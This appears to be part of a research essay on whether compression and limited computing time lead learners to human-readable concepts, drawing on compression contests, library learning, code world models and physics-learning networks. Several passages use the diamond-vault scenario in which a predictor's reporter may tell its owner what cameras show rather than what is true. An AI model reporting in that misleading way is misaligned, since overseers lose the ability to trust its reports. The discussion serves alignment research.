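These results support a weaker version of Ruthenis's argument. Simple laws make higher-level descriptions redundant only for a learner that has time to compute the laws' consequences. Finzi and colleagues expect that a learner that can't simulate Conway's Game of Life cell by cell has to use something like gliders, although they haven't proved it. On this account, limited computing time makes the concept "glider" explicit in the program rather than only recoverable from it.

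The number of such concepts in a model depends on how much computing time it has. With very little time, a learner can't use even gliders. With more, it can learn more kinds of object and more of their collisions, and with enough time to run the rule, it needs none of them. Finzi and colleagues think this last stage is unusual, and that with natural data and realistic limits on computing time, more computing will generally reveal more structure. They also expect the number of useful patterns in the Game of Life to grow without limit as the grid gets larger. A fast machine might therefore use thousands of patterns that no person has named, along with the few that people know.

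The variables also depend on what the learner has to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written in two formats, with the moves followed by the final position or the position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but reconstructing the moves from the position is hard, and the second format had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it were better at a new task, judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles. The harder format seems to have produced a richer representation of the board.

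The amount of structure in a program doesn't determine which variables it uses. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) study an approximate epiplexity score that other researchers designed for training networks. They construct two representations of the same inputs that get identical scores. A simple classifier can sort the inputs perfectly using one representation but does no better than chance using the other. Their result is about the approximation, but epiplexity itself is also just a number of bits, so it doesn't specify the variables either.

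On balance, a time limit helps the diamond's owner. A predictor that can't track every atom in the vault will probably need variables for objects that keep their shape and stay where someone puts them, such as the diamond. But it might instead use variables for how things look on camera, if those took less computation and predicted the footage equally well.

Limiting the reporter's running time is less promising. In the Game of Life appendix, the translator must check every cell in an object's pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the object's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people observe large objects more coarsely, so the time to simulate their reasoning grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is faster than the translator as well as shorter.

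## How long an accurate model of rich data has to be

A predictor with limited time may well need variables for solid objects, but a model that uses only familiar variables can still be too long for anyone to read. The examples so far have mostly been small enough to work out by hand. The simplest accurate model of an encyclopedia, a year of video or a whole society might be anywhere from one page long to long enough to fill a library.

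### Where regularities end

Kolmogorov's idea of separating the meaningful information in a string from the accidental has an exact form, which he proposed in 1974. A model in this scheme is a finite set S of strings that includes the observed string x. The model part of the two-part code describes the set, which takes K(S) bits, and the data part picks x out of it, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The *structure function* gives the fewest bits the data part can take when the model's complexity is at most k:

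h_x(k) = the smallest log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k

A set S containing x is a *sufficient statistic* for x if K(S) + log₂|S| is about equal to K(x), so that describing x in two parts takes almost no extra bits. The simplest such set is the *minimal sufficient statistic*.

Suppose someone records which of a building's 100 lamps are on, once an hour for 100 hours. A coin toss for each lamp decided whether it is normally on or off, and 1,000 of the 10,000 readings, scattered at random, differ from the lamp's normal state. The table compares four models of the record. The complexities of the first two models are invented, and the other figures follow from them by counting.

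| Model | K(S) | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record is possible | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Each lamp has a normal state, and 1,000 readings differ from it | 60 | 4,784 | 4,844 |
| The same, with each lamp's normal state listed | 160 | 4,684 | 4,844 |
| The record itself | 4,844 | 0 | 4,844 |

The structure function stays near 10,000 until k reaches 60, then drops to 4,784. After that it falls by one bit for each bit added to the model, which only moves information from one part of the description to the other. The second model is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic.

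The minimal sufficient statistic leaves out facts that most people would count as knowledge. The caretaker certainly knows something in knowing that lamp 17 is normally on, and it helps to predict the lamp's next reading. But a coin toss decided each lamp's normal state, so no rule can give it in less than one bit. The statistic therefore omits all 100 normal states and contains only the rule that lamps have them. A useful predictor needs these facts as well, and for rich data they could take up far more room than the rules.

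The mathematics does not guarantee that the rules are short either. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that a structure function can have any shape, within some obvious limits. For some strings, no short model helps much, and the simplest sufficient one is enormous. Telling whether a given string is one of these is even harder than estimating K(x). We can approach K(x) steadily from above, but according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, no procedure can steadily approach the function that gives how well the best model of each complexity fits.

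### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

The Hutter Prize is the longest-running attempt to measure the length of a description of rich data. Funded by Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, it has paid people since 2006 for compressing text from the English Wikipedia. The text is now enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of Wikipedia from March 2006. Entrants' programs must reproduce it exactly on an ordinary computer with 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor. The size of the programs counts towards the total size, so hiding the text inside them gains nothing.

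As of April 2026, the latest winner listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* was fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. Its total size was 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists the self-extracting archive alone at 110,351,665 bytes. The prize rules add the size of the compressor, which presumably accounts for the other 441,463 bytes. The decompressor inside the archive is probably about as big.

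The program works by context mixing. Many small predictors each estimate the chance that the next bit is a 1, using different evidence such as the last few letters or the current word, and a mixer learns how much weight to give each. According to *fx2-cmix*, the program's documentation, the changes since the previous winner include language processing, a dictionary transform and a new order for the articles.

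Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file but allows more time and memory, and doesn't count the compressor. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry that reached 105,388,353 bytes using only a neural network to predict. The table compares it with some other entries, in millions of bytes (MB).

| Program | How it predicts | Decompressor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Finds repeated strings and counts symbols | 0.04 MB | 322.6 MB |
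| ppmd | Counts which characters have followed the last few | 0.01 MB | 184.0 MB |
| fx2-cmix | Mixes many predictors | Inside the archive | 110.4 MB |
| nncp | Trains a neural network on the text as it goes | 0.63 MB | 107.3 MB |
| tufazip | Does the same, from a partly trained network | 4.33 MB of starting weights, plus code | 105.4 MB |

Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that a dozen programs that combine several methods can now beat tufazip, and that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

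All of these decompressors are small, but programs like nncp learn the regularities of Wikipedia while they decode, and the archive contains extra bits to make up for their poor early predictions. The size of the decompressor therefore doesn't show that those regularities fit into a few megabytes. By the end of decoding, tufazip's network has 163 million learned parameters, which at 16 bits each would fill 326 MB, three times the size of the archive.

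This limits how much information the network can hold. Anyone with the archive could run the decompressor and print the final parameters instead of the text, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the parameters is at most about 843 million bits, or 5.2 bits per parameter. The network that tufazip starts from has 34 million parameters stored in 4.33 MB, or about one bit each. These figures show that a network's parameter count can greatly overstate the length of the model it represents, but they don't measure how much a language model could store per parameter. The first figure would hold even if the network had memorised every accidental detail of the text.

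Mahoney's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many bytes go to learning. The archive that nncp produces takes 14.9 MB for the first 100 million bytes of text, but an average of only 10.2 MB for each later 100 million. Some of that 32% drop must come from the text itself, because gzip also does 13% better on the later stretches, and it can't use anything more than about 32,000 bytes back. If the first stretch had been as easy to compress as the later ones, nncp might have needed 13.0 MB for it. The 2.8 MB difference between that and the later average would then be the bytes that went to learning things that helped compress later text, much as in the rougher way of estimating epiplexity.

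This estimate is crude because the two runs may have used different settings and the network keeps learning after the first stretch, so the true figure could easily be several times larger. Still, the estimate suggests that the regularities nncp found take megabytes to state, and that most of its archive consists of words and facts it could not have predicted.

The best model of one gigabyte of text is also a poor guide to the best model of far more data. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is a terabyte longer but saves a hundredth of a bit per byte reduces the total length of model and compressed data only after about 800 terabytes of text. The best model of enwik9, which is one gigabyte, therefore can't be anything like GPT-5. A learner that received footage from every camera in a city would soon have enough data to justify a model of that size, just as Brown's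 longer pattern became the better choice once there were enough frames.

### Programs written for one sequence

The programs in these contests are general learners, tuned to Wikipedia. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed the definition of Kolmogorov complexity more closely by asking language models for the shortest program that prints a particular sequence. Running a program shows whether it prints the sequence, and the length of any program that does is an upper bound on the sequence's complexity.

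One example is a list of 74 numbers that takes 592 bits to write out. Gzip can't shorten it. A language model that predicts each number in turn compresses it to 416 bits, not counting the size of the model itself. A six-line program produces the list in 320 bits. Three of its lines generate evenly spaced runs of numbers, one copies part of an earlier list, and one joins the pieces together. The remaining line writes out the numbers that follow no pattern, and it takes 181 bits, more than half of the program.

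The natural data were 128-byte pieces of recorded speech, Wikipedia and human DNA. Llama-3.1-405B's programs failed to reproduce them 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. On synthetic sequences generated by short random programs, Llama's programs failed 66% of the time, while the paper gives both 45% and 55% for GPT-4o. Some of the wrong programs were too simple, and other programs only repeated the input in a complicated way.

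Yoran and colleagues also trained much smaller models on up to a million pairs of programs and outputs. On synthetic sequences, these models beat the large ones by more than 40% and compressed better than gzip, but they did poorly on real data.

The large models date from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. The results on real data may also be weak because the samples are short, which better models can't change. A 128-byte piece of Wikipedia is only 1,024 bits, too short to justify defining even a small dictionary, so the shortest program for most such pieces probably does little more than quote the text. Regularities like grammar shorten a description only when there is enough text to use them on, and none of the models did well on long sequences.

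### How much shorter the shortest program might be

All of these lengths are upper bounds. Nobody can compute K, so there may be a much shorter program for enwik9 that nobody has found. Hutter says in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that one can't even prove any interesting lower bound.

Hutter offers two informal estimates instead. Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. At 0.6 bits per character, enwik9 would compress to 75 MB. The tufazip archive uses 0.84 bits per character, which is already well inside Shannon's range, although about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup rather than prose.

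The other estimate is for a program that simulates the whole universe, assuming that the universe's laws and starting state are simple. Hutter allows about 100 bits for finding the file in the simulation and about 10,000 for reading it, so the whole program might be only a few kilobytes long. It could be far longer if it had to record truly random quantum events.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mostly because the second doesn't account for running time. The programs that people can run take about 100 MB. These totals are falling slowly, with the Hutter Prize record improving by only 5% between 2019 and 2024.

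### Long models and strange ones

A model's length does not determine how hard it is to understand. Massalin's sign function has only four instructions, but most programmers would need time to see why it works. A telephone directory is easy to understand, even though it has hundreds of pages.

Suppose two models of a country of 10 million people each take 50 MB. One lists every person's home and employer, at 40 bits per person. The other uses 5,000 variables that nobody has a name for, and lists how strongly each one affects each of the others, at 16 bits per effect. If neither list follows any pattern, the two models are equally complex. The structure function doesn't distinguish them either, because it treats both lists as accidental, like the normal states of the lamps. But anyone can look up a neighbour in the first model and understand the answer. In the second, a single prediction might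 depend on thousands of numbers, like the mass of correlations that worries Christiano and colleagues.

None of the compression results measure how much of a good model is of each kind, but there is some indirect evidence for text. Hutter takes a paragraph about HTML, removes twelve words and asks what a reader would need to know to restore them. Simple pattern matching is enough for a few, but others require English grammar, the idea of counting or some knowledge of markup languages. People can put all of this knowledge into words, as one would expect for an encyclopedia that people wrote for other people. A good model of Wikipedia is therefore probably long mainly because it contains many ordinary facts, though a compressor could use the same knowledge without storing it in the terms people use.

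Some useful regularities would be new to most readers but easy to learn. For example, Hutter Prize entrants might save bits by noticing that typing errors such as "y" for "z" depend on the keyboard layout, and therefore on the country an article is about. An editor would call these errors noise but would understand the pattern at once.

Footage from the diamond's vault is a harder case. Hutter left pictures and video out of the contest partly because compression would then mostly involve modelling physics rather than thought. The footage records light and shadow, which people didn't produce to communicate with one another, so there is less reason to expect that people already have words for the facts a model needs.

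Code golf makes programs hard to read, but this matters less for rich data because the program is a tiny part of these totals. Hutter points out that decompressors are typically smaller than 100 KB, so making one unreadable can save very little. A search for the very shortest description would still sacrifice readability for that saving. But a learner that accepted a description 1% longer than tufazip's could use the extra megabyte to keep its code tidy.

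Length is still a problem even when every part of a model is clear. If ordinary prose holds about one bit per character, a megabyte of incompressible information would fill 8 million characters of prose, which takes about 90 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The 2.8 MB that nncp seems to have used for early learning would take about 250 hours. Tufazip's whole archive would take more than 9,000 hours, nearly as long as the original billion bytes. Compression saves so little reading time because it removes the redundancy that makes prose easy to read.

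The owner of the diamond doesn't have to read everything, though. Ruthenis notes that people can use something as large as Wikipedia by looking up the part they need. If "diamond" depended on 200 definitions of 500 bits each, she could read all of them in a little over an hour, however long the rest of the model was. If the answer instead depended on a twentieth of a 50 MB table, she would have about 220 hours of reading for one question, and might still not understand the answer.

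## Programs found by compression and programs written by language models

Some learning systems produce programs that people can read. One group shortens a collection of programs by turning their shared parts into reusable routines. Another uses language models to write rules that predict what will happen next in a game. Both often produce code with recognisable concepts, but people supplied many of those concepts, especially in the second group.

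### Shortening many programs at once

*Library learning* starts with a set of tasks and a small programming language. The system finds a program for each task, looks for code that recurs, and collects it in a library of routines that all the programs can call. It tries to minimise

length of the library + total length of the programs when they use the library

This is a two-part code, with the library as the model part and the programs as the data part.

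*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three programs, which contain 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). The paper's system, Stitch, finds the routine f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. If each number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, the definition adds five symbols. Each use replaces three symbols with one, which saves six across the three programs, so the total falls by one. But "three plus the product of two numbers" isn't a concept anyone needs a word for. With so few programs, a pattern that repeats by coincidence can save as many symbols as a meaningful one.

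The objective also doesn't guarantee a tidy library, because one routine could unpack all the solutions from a single compressed block, as in the schemes for finding oak trees. Library learners avoid this in practice because they can search only for routines fairly close to code they already have.

### What DreamCoder rediscovered

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) was for some years the leading library learner. In each cycle, it searches for programs that solve its tasks, rewrites the solutions to expose shared routines, and trains a neural network, partly on problems it has made up, to guide the next search.

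The rewriting step matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from each. In DreamCoder's most basic language, both are long recursive programs, and there are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them within the limits of the search. One of these rewrites exposes a shared part that applies any given function to every item in a list. Programmers have called this routine "map" for decades.

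Routines can also build on one another. While working on lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program takes five function calls. In the starting language, the same program takes 32 calls, and a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

Given only arithmetic and a few list operations, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Along the way it built routines for adding vectors, taking inner products and measuring lengths, as well as a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. In another experiment, it started with only a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and solved 20 introductory programming exercises, using about a year of processor time in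 total. It defined its other list routines in terms of two operations, "fold" and "unfold", which computer scientists had already identified as basic.

These are explicit concepts, and DreamCoder found them without reading any human text. Compression helped it solve new problems, since versions that couldn't form new routines, or that only stored whole solutions for reuse, solved fewer of them. This is good evidence for Ruthenis's claim that storing shared information once can produce parts that people recognise.

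But people chose the problems DreamCoder solved, and so influenced what its solutions had in common. The physics formulas came from revision sheets for school and medical exams, and DreamCoder received numerical examples of each formula with the relevant quantities already separated and vectors already written as lists. Physicists had used inner products to write many of those formulas. DreamCoder showed that compression can recover a vocabulary from formulas people wrote with it, which is much easier than finding the vocabulary in raw measurements of moving objects. Ellis and colleagues say they deliberately built in ingredients they knew to be useful, and that much real-world data is far messier.

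The limits on the search may also have made the results more readable. DreamCoder could reach a sorting program only through intermediate routines, each useful for an easier task, which is roughly how a person would learn to sort. A search with unlimited time could skip those steps, so DreamCoder's success is weak evidence about the shortest library for its tasks.

### Whether people can read the libraries

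Stitch finds routines of similar quality 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method. In a collection of programs that draw nuts and bolts, it built up routines for regular polygons and rings of circles. However, Bowers and colleagues measured quality by how much the routines compress the programs, so their results don't show how many of the routines a person would understand.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamCoder's libraries as "not necessarily interpretable", because reading them takes knowledge of both the subject and lambda calculus. Stitch gives its routines labels such as "fn_42", so LILO has a language model name and describe the routines that Stitch finds. In a set of text-editing tasks, fn_42 matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the language model named it "vowel_regex". A later routine for replacing consonants could then refer to "not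 vowel_regex".

Grand and colleagues also tested how the names affected a language model's ability to write programs with the library. The table gives the average share of new tasks the model solved over three runs.

| Tasks | No library | Unnamed routines | Named routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Answering questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

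The model did worse at all three kinds of task with the unnamed routines, and naming them only partly reversed the decline. But the routines were useful to an ordinary search program, which ignores names. It solved 51% of the tasks with the unnamed text-editing library, compared with 22% using the starting language alone. A routine can therefore capture real structure and still be hard for a reader to use. The reader here was an early language model and the results varied a lot between runs, so a person might do better or worse.

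Names can also mislead. LILO's language model gave two polygon routines names that described their loops but not the shapes they drew, and it described a length in one routine as doubling when it stayed constant. A variable named "diamond_present" would mislead the diamond's owner in the same way if it tracked whether the camera showed a diamond, though with a program she could at least check the definition.

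A small test of human preferences is more encouraging for compression. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), four people chose between pairs of rewritten programs for 19 sets of programming problems. Their choices agreed best with a minimum description length score, although counting tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process, also worked reasonably well. The judges had helped write the paper but didn't know the scores. All the candidates were ordinary code with helper functions, so the test shows that people like concise code of a familiar kind, not that they would like the shortest code possible.

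### World models written as code

The other kind of system is closer to the predictor in the diamond's vault, because its program has to predict observations. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and ropes and jumps over skulls to reach a key. The system starts from a recording of less than a minute of play.

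PoE-World's model consists of many small Python programs. One makes the player drift left while standing on a conveyor belt, and another sends the player upwards if they press the jump button on a platform. Each program predicts only one property of one type of object. The system combines the programs by raising each one's probabilities to a power, which serves as that program's weight, and multiplying the results. It adjusts the weights to fit the recording and deletes programs whose weights are close to zero.

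The PoE-World paper mainly compares its system with WorldCoder, an earlier system that has a language model write one program for the whole environment. On 1,000 test frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's model let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game. A planner using PoE-World's model reached the key in five of nine attempts, while a standard learning method that used no world model never reached it, even after 20 million steps. At Pong, the standard method eventually won easily, but PoE-World still lost.

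PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. The original game came on a cartridge that held only a few kilobytes, and its code predicts every frame perfectly. PoE-World's model is readable, but it is far longer than the original code and much less accurate.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tries a similar approach in a harder setting. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. It gets one attempt, with no goals or rewards. A language model explores until the character dies, usually after about 400 steps, and then writes a "law" for each kind of change it saw. Every law has a condition and an effect. For example, if the player faces stone and has a pickaxe, using the pickaxe adds one stone to the player's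 supplies. Another law moves nearby zombies towards the player.

To test the laws, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state of the game with six to ten false ones and checked whether the model ranked the true one as most likely. They also had the model predict the next state and counted the corrections the prediction needed.

| Method | True state ranked first | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
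| Random guessing | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, with PoE-World's weighting method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, with no learned weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

OneLife did best at picking out the true state but failed more than four times in five. Its laws were good enough to identify the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting zombies, in all three situations the researchers tried. Exploration was a major weakness, as the language model often failed to work out what it needed for advanced tools and lost some information it had found earlier in the same attempt.

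### Where the familiar concepts came from

A reader can easily follow the laws of both systems, but the systems were given most of the concepts in those laws. Neither had to discover that the screen shows objects. PoE-World receives a list of objects with labels such as "player", "rope" and "ladder", along with a test for whether two objects are touching. OneLife receives a description of the game's state that already has entries for zombies, cows, stone and pickaxes.

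The instructions also require readable answers. PoE-World first prompts GPT-4o to explain a change in English, for instance that touching a ladder sets the player's vertical speed, and then to turn the explanation into Python. OneLife asks for small laws that each cover one aspect of the game, with a descriptive name and a plain-language summary. A variable that nobody could describe in a sentence is therefore unlikely to appear in the resulting programs.

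The language model adds a further bias, which would remain even if the instructions were neutral. It assigns a probability to every program it might write, and an efficient code based on those probabilities would give a program a length of

−log₂ P(program)

bits, where P depends on both the model's training and its instructions. This effective length can be very different from the length of the text. LILO's vowel routine is a good example. In a language that treats all letters alike, choosing five letters takes 5 × log₂ 26, or about 23.5 bits. A language model that has just read a task about vowels might give each correct letter a 95% probability, and all five would then take about 0.4 bits. The set b, f, k, q and w is just as long on the page, but it would still take roughly 23.5 bits. The language model makes "vowel" short because people already use the concept.

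Readable programs from such a system are therefore weak evidence that compression favours human concepts. The language model was trained on human code and text, so it would probably produce readable programs whether or not the shortest model of the game used those concepts.

Both systems show signs of this bias. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much better at writing simple Python than programs that state probabilities, presumably because simple Python is far more common in its training data. Khan and colleagues offer the same explanation for trouble with a rare planning language. One of OneLife's laws lets the player's health recover up to 20. Health never gets that high in Crafter, but 20 is the maximum in Minecraft, a much more famous game of the same kind. The language model may well have taken the number from its training data.

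### What this prior may cost

This prior helps the diamond's owner when two models predict the footage equally well, as does a library of human concepts built into the programming language. Problems arise when the better model needs variables that people have no words for.

An ideal learner with this prior would still switch to the unfamiliar variables once doing so saved enough bits on the data. But real systems find programs by sampling from the language model, and they can't choose one they never sample. A program with an effective length of 40 bits turns up about once in a trillion samples. More footage helps only if it changes what the model proposes, for example when the prompt includes cases where its earlier rules failed. The invariance theorem also gives only a weak guarantee here. Its constant is enormous because a computer needs the language model itself to interpret these codes,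 and that model may have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Nobody knows how much of these systems' inaccuracy comes from missing variables. Much of it could come from poor exploration and the limits of older language models such as GPT-4o, which is far behind current ones. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues list "not everything is nice objects" among the lessons of their project, and they think fine-grained details will require mixing programs with neural networks, which would make the more accurate model partly unreadable again.

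### Separating compression from the human prior

Renaming everything could help separate the two influences. Crafter's zombies could become "type 7" and its stone "material 3", with the rules unchanged. If a language model still wrote a law that made type 7 approach the player, that would suggest the law came more from the observations. But renaming alone isn't enough, because the model might recognise the game from its structure or know that creatures in games tend to chase people.

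A better experiment would also change the physics. Researchers could design worlds in which two sets of rules fit the observations equally well. In one set, a creature moves according to its distance from the player, and in the other, according to an unfamiliar quantity, such as the remainder when x + 3y is divided by 5, where x and y are the creature's coordinates. The researchers would start with two sets of equal length in a plain programming language, then make the unfamiliar set shorter by 10 bits, 20 bits and so on.

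A learner that chose rules only by their length in that language would switch as soon as the unfamiliar rules became shorter. If a language model switched only when they were 60 bits shorter, its preference for the familiar concept would equal about 60 bits. Repeating the test in several plain languages would show how much the result depended on the choice of language, and repeating it with meaningless names would show how much of the preference came from the meanings of the names.

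This would measure the human prior, but not whether human concepts are short descriptions of the real world. Testing that would require running a library learner with no language model on ordinary recordings that nobody had divided into objects, starting from several different sets of primitives. If routines for solid objects and contact kept appearing, compression would explain them. DreamCoder comes closest to this test, but its tasks were small and people had chosen the quantities it worked with.

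## Which variables neural networks find when they learn to predict

Neural networks can learn from raw video without anyone first dividing it into objects or choosing the quantities, which brings them closer than DreamCoder to the missing test. But a trained network isn't the shortest program for its data, because gradient descent reduces prediction errors without measuring program length. The variables a network finds are evidence about compression only to the extent that training happens to favour simple functions.

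### How strongly training favours simple functions

A rule that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has a table of 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ such rules. Picking one uniformly at random gives about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of getting "always yes". Picking a neural network's weights at random gives very different odds. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment of this kind in which a rule's probability roughly tracked 2 to the power of minus its estimated complexity, which is the form of the Solomonoff prior. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar finding by Mingard and colleagues in 2025. They also weakened the bias toward simple rules by moving the networks into a "chaotic" regime, and those networks generalised less well.

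The first experiment estimated complexity using Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated strings. The binary digits of π would appear random by this measure, although a short program can print them. *Solomonoff induction* also points out that every predictor favours whatever is short in some code, and questions whether it is meaningful to treat this particular bias as a proxy for Solomonoff's. By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, already a standard practice, amounts to a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity.

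Neural networks can fail to find very short programs. In the epiplexity experiments, they made no progress on rule 30, a cellular automaton whose rule takes 8 bits to state. Evidence from networks therefore tells us more directly about learners with limited time than about the shortest program.

### Counting the variables in a video

A colour video frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two, the angle and angular velocity, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find such short descriptions from video without using any physics. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. For each, they trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, passing all the information through a much shorter list of numbers.

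They then estimated how many independent variables the list contained by counting neighbours. If the states lie along a line, doubling the search distance around a state doubles the number of neighbours found. If they fill a surface, the number quadruples, and with four variables it grows sixteenfold. A second network then compressed the list into that many variables.

The variable counts were right wherever physicists know the answer, such as four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. The raw estimate for the rigid one was 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022), which is closer to five. Chen and colleagues round to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so their method uses a little prior knowledge of physics.

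The variables were harder to recognise. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the pendulum's arms, but the researchers found no good match for the other two among the velocities, energies and various combinations they tried. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. A small extra network could roughly recover the familiar variables from the four, with errors of about 10 degrees for the two angles and about 90 and 130 degrees a second for the angular velocities.

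This result is expected from the method, because any smooth, reversible scrambling of four variables carries the same information, and the training doesn't favour one version over another. The result is evidence against the idea that predicting accurately with the fewest variables is enough to produce human ones. It is weaker evidence about the shortest program, because Chen and colleagues didn't count the length of the code that turns the variables into pictures, and convenient variables might shorten that code. The method didn't use human language, although the researchers did decide what to film and kept each system separate.

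### Kepler's variables and Newton's

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

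Vafa and colleagues tested which variables the network relied on by training it a little further on small new tasks and looking at how it extended the examples to other orbits. A network that used masses, relative positions and relative velocities should give similar answers for orbits where these are similar, but this one didn't. They also trained it to output the strength of the force on each planet, then fitted a formula to its answers for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model that received the true variables gave the correct law every time.

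Part of this test was unfair because very little about a planet's mass can be inferred from its positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same orbit. Telling them apart doesn't help a predictor, just as it doesn't help to tell a real diamond from a fake that no sensor could detect. This doesn't explain why some formulas left out distance, though.

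Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Five kinds of network learned to predict legal moves about 90% of the time or better. When the researchers trained these networks further to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

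The networks predicted well without relying on the familiar variables, so these results look like a small version of the Alignment Research Center's worry. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The coordinates were divided into bins, neighbouring bins started out as unrelated tokens, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. They instead gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct errors.

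These networks learned recognisable physics, but the kind of physics depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from a network's internal state, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Newton's forces | Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

For a short time step t, the next position is approximately

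2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which gives the force, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The network that saw 100 positions predicted more accurately because fitting many points made it less sensitive to noise.

Newton's and Kepler's variables are both human concepts, which is encouraging for the optimists, and the networks couldn't have learned them from human text or pictures, because simulated orbits contain neither. However, Newton's variables became precise only after people restricted what the network could see, and the more accurate network used Kepler's. This supports the view that accuracy and shortness aren't enough to select the variables. The researchers also tested only for quantities they already knew, so they would have missed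 any useful variable that has no name.

### Whether two "AI scientists" agree

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy computes a single number S from a position x and a velocity y, then predicts the acceleration by combining 172 terms, most of them built from the derivatives of S. It may use a different S for each physical system, but it must combine the terms the same way for all of them.

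Physicists have two standard theories of roughly this form. In the Hamiltonian version, S is kinetic energy plus potential energy. In the Lagrangian version, it is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Both give the right acceleration, −x, for a weight on a spring:

- Hamiltonian: S = ½y² + ½x², and the acceleration is −∂S/∂x = −x.
- Lagrangian: S = ½y² − ½x², and the acceleration is ∂S/∂x divided by ∂²S/∂y², which is −x divided by 1.

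When Fu and colleagues trained neural networks only on springs and pendulums, more than 90% of the networks learned something close to Hamiltonian mechanics. As they added gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, most of the networks switched to Lagrangian mechanics, and the networks used fewer terms. This supports Ruthenis's preference for varied data, because a theory that must cover more cases leaves less room for arbitrary choices.

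The experiment's setup makes the agreement less impressive. Fu and colleagues point out that the coordinates they supplied prevent the Hamiltonian version from working well on the harder systems, so the shift away from it isn't very surprising. They also designed the network around the derivatives of a single function, which is how physicists write these theories, so the familiar form of the answer came largely from the design rather than from the simulated data. Even with that help, one AI scientist used 42 significant terms for the spring, where −x alone would have been enough.

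### Whether networks are converging

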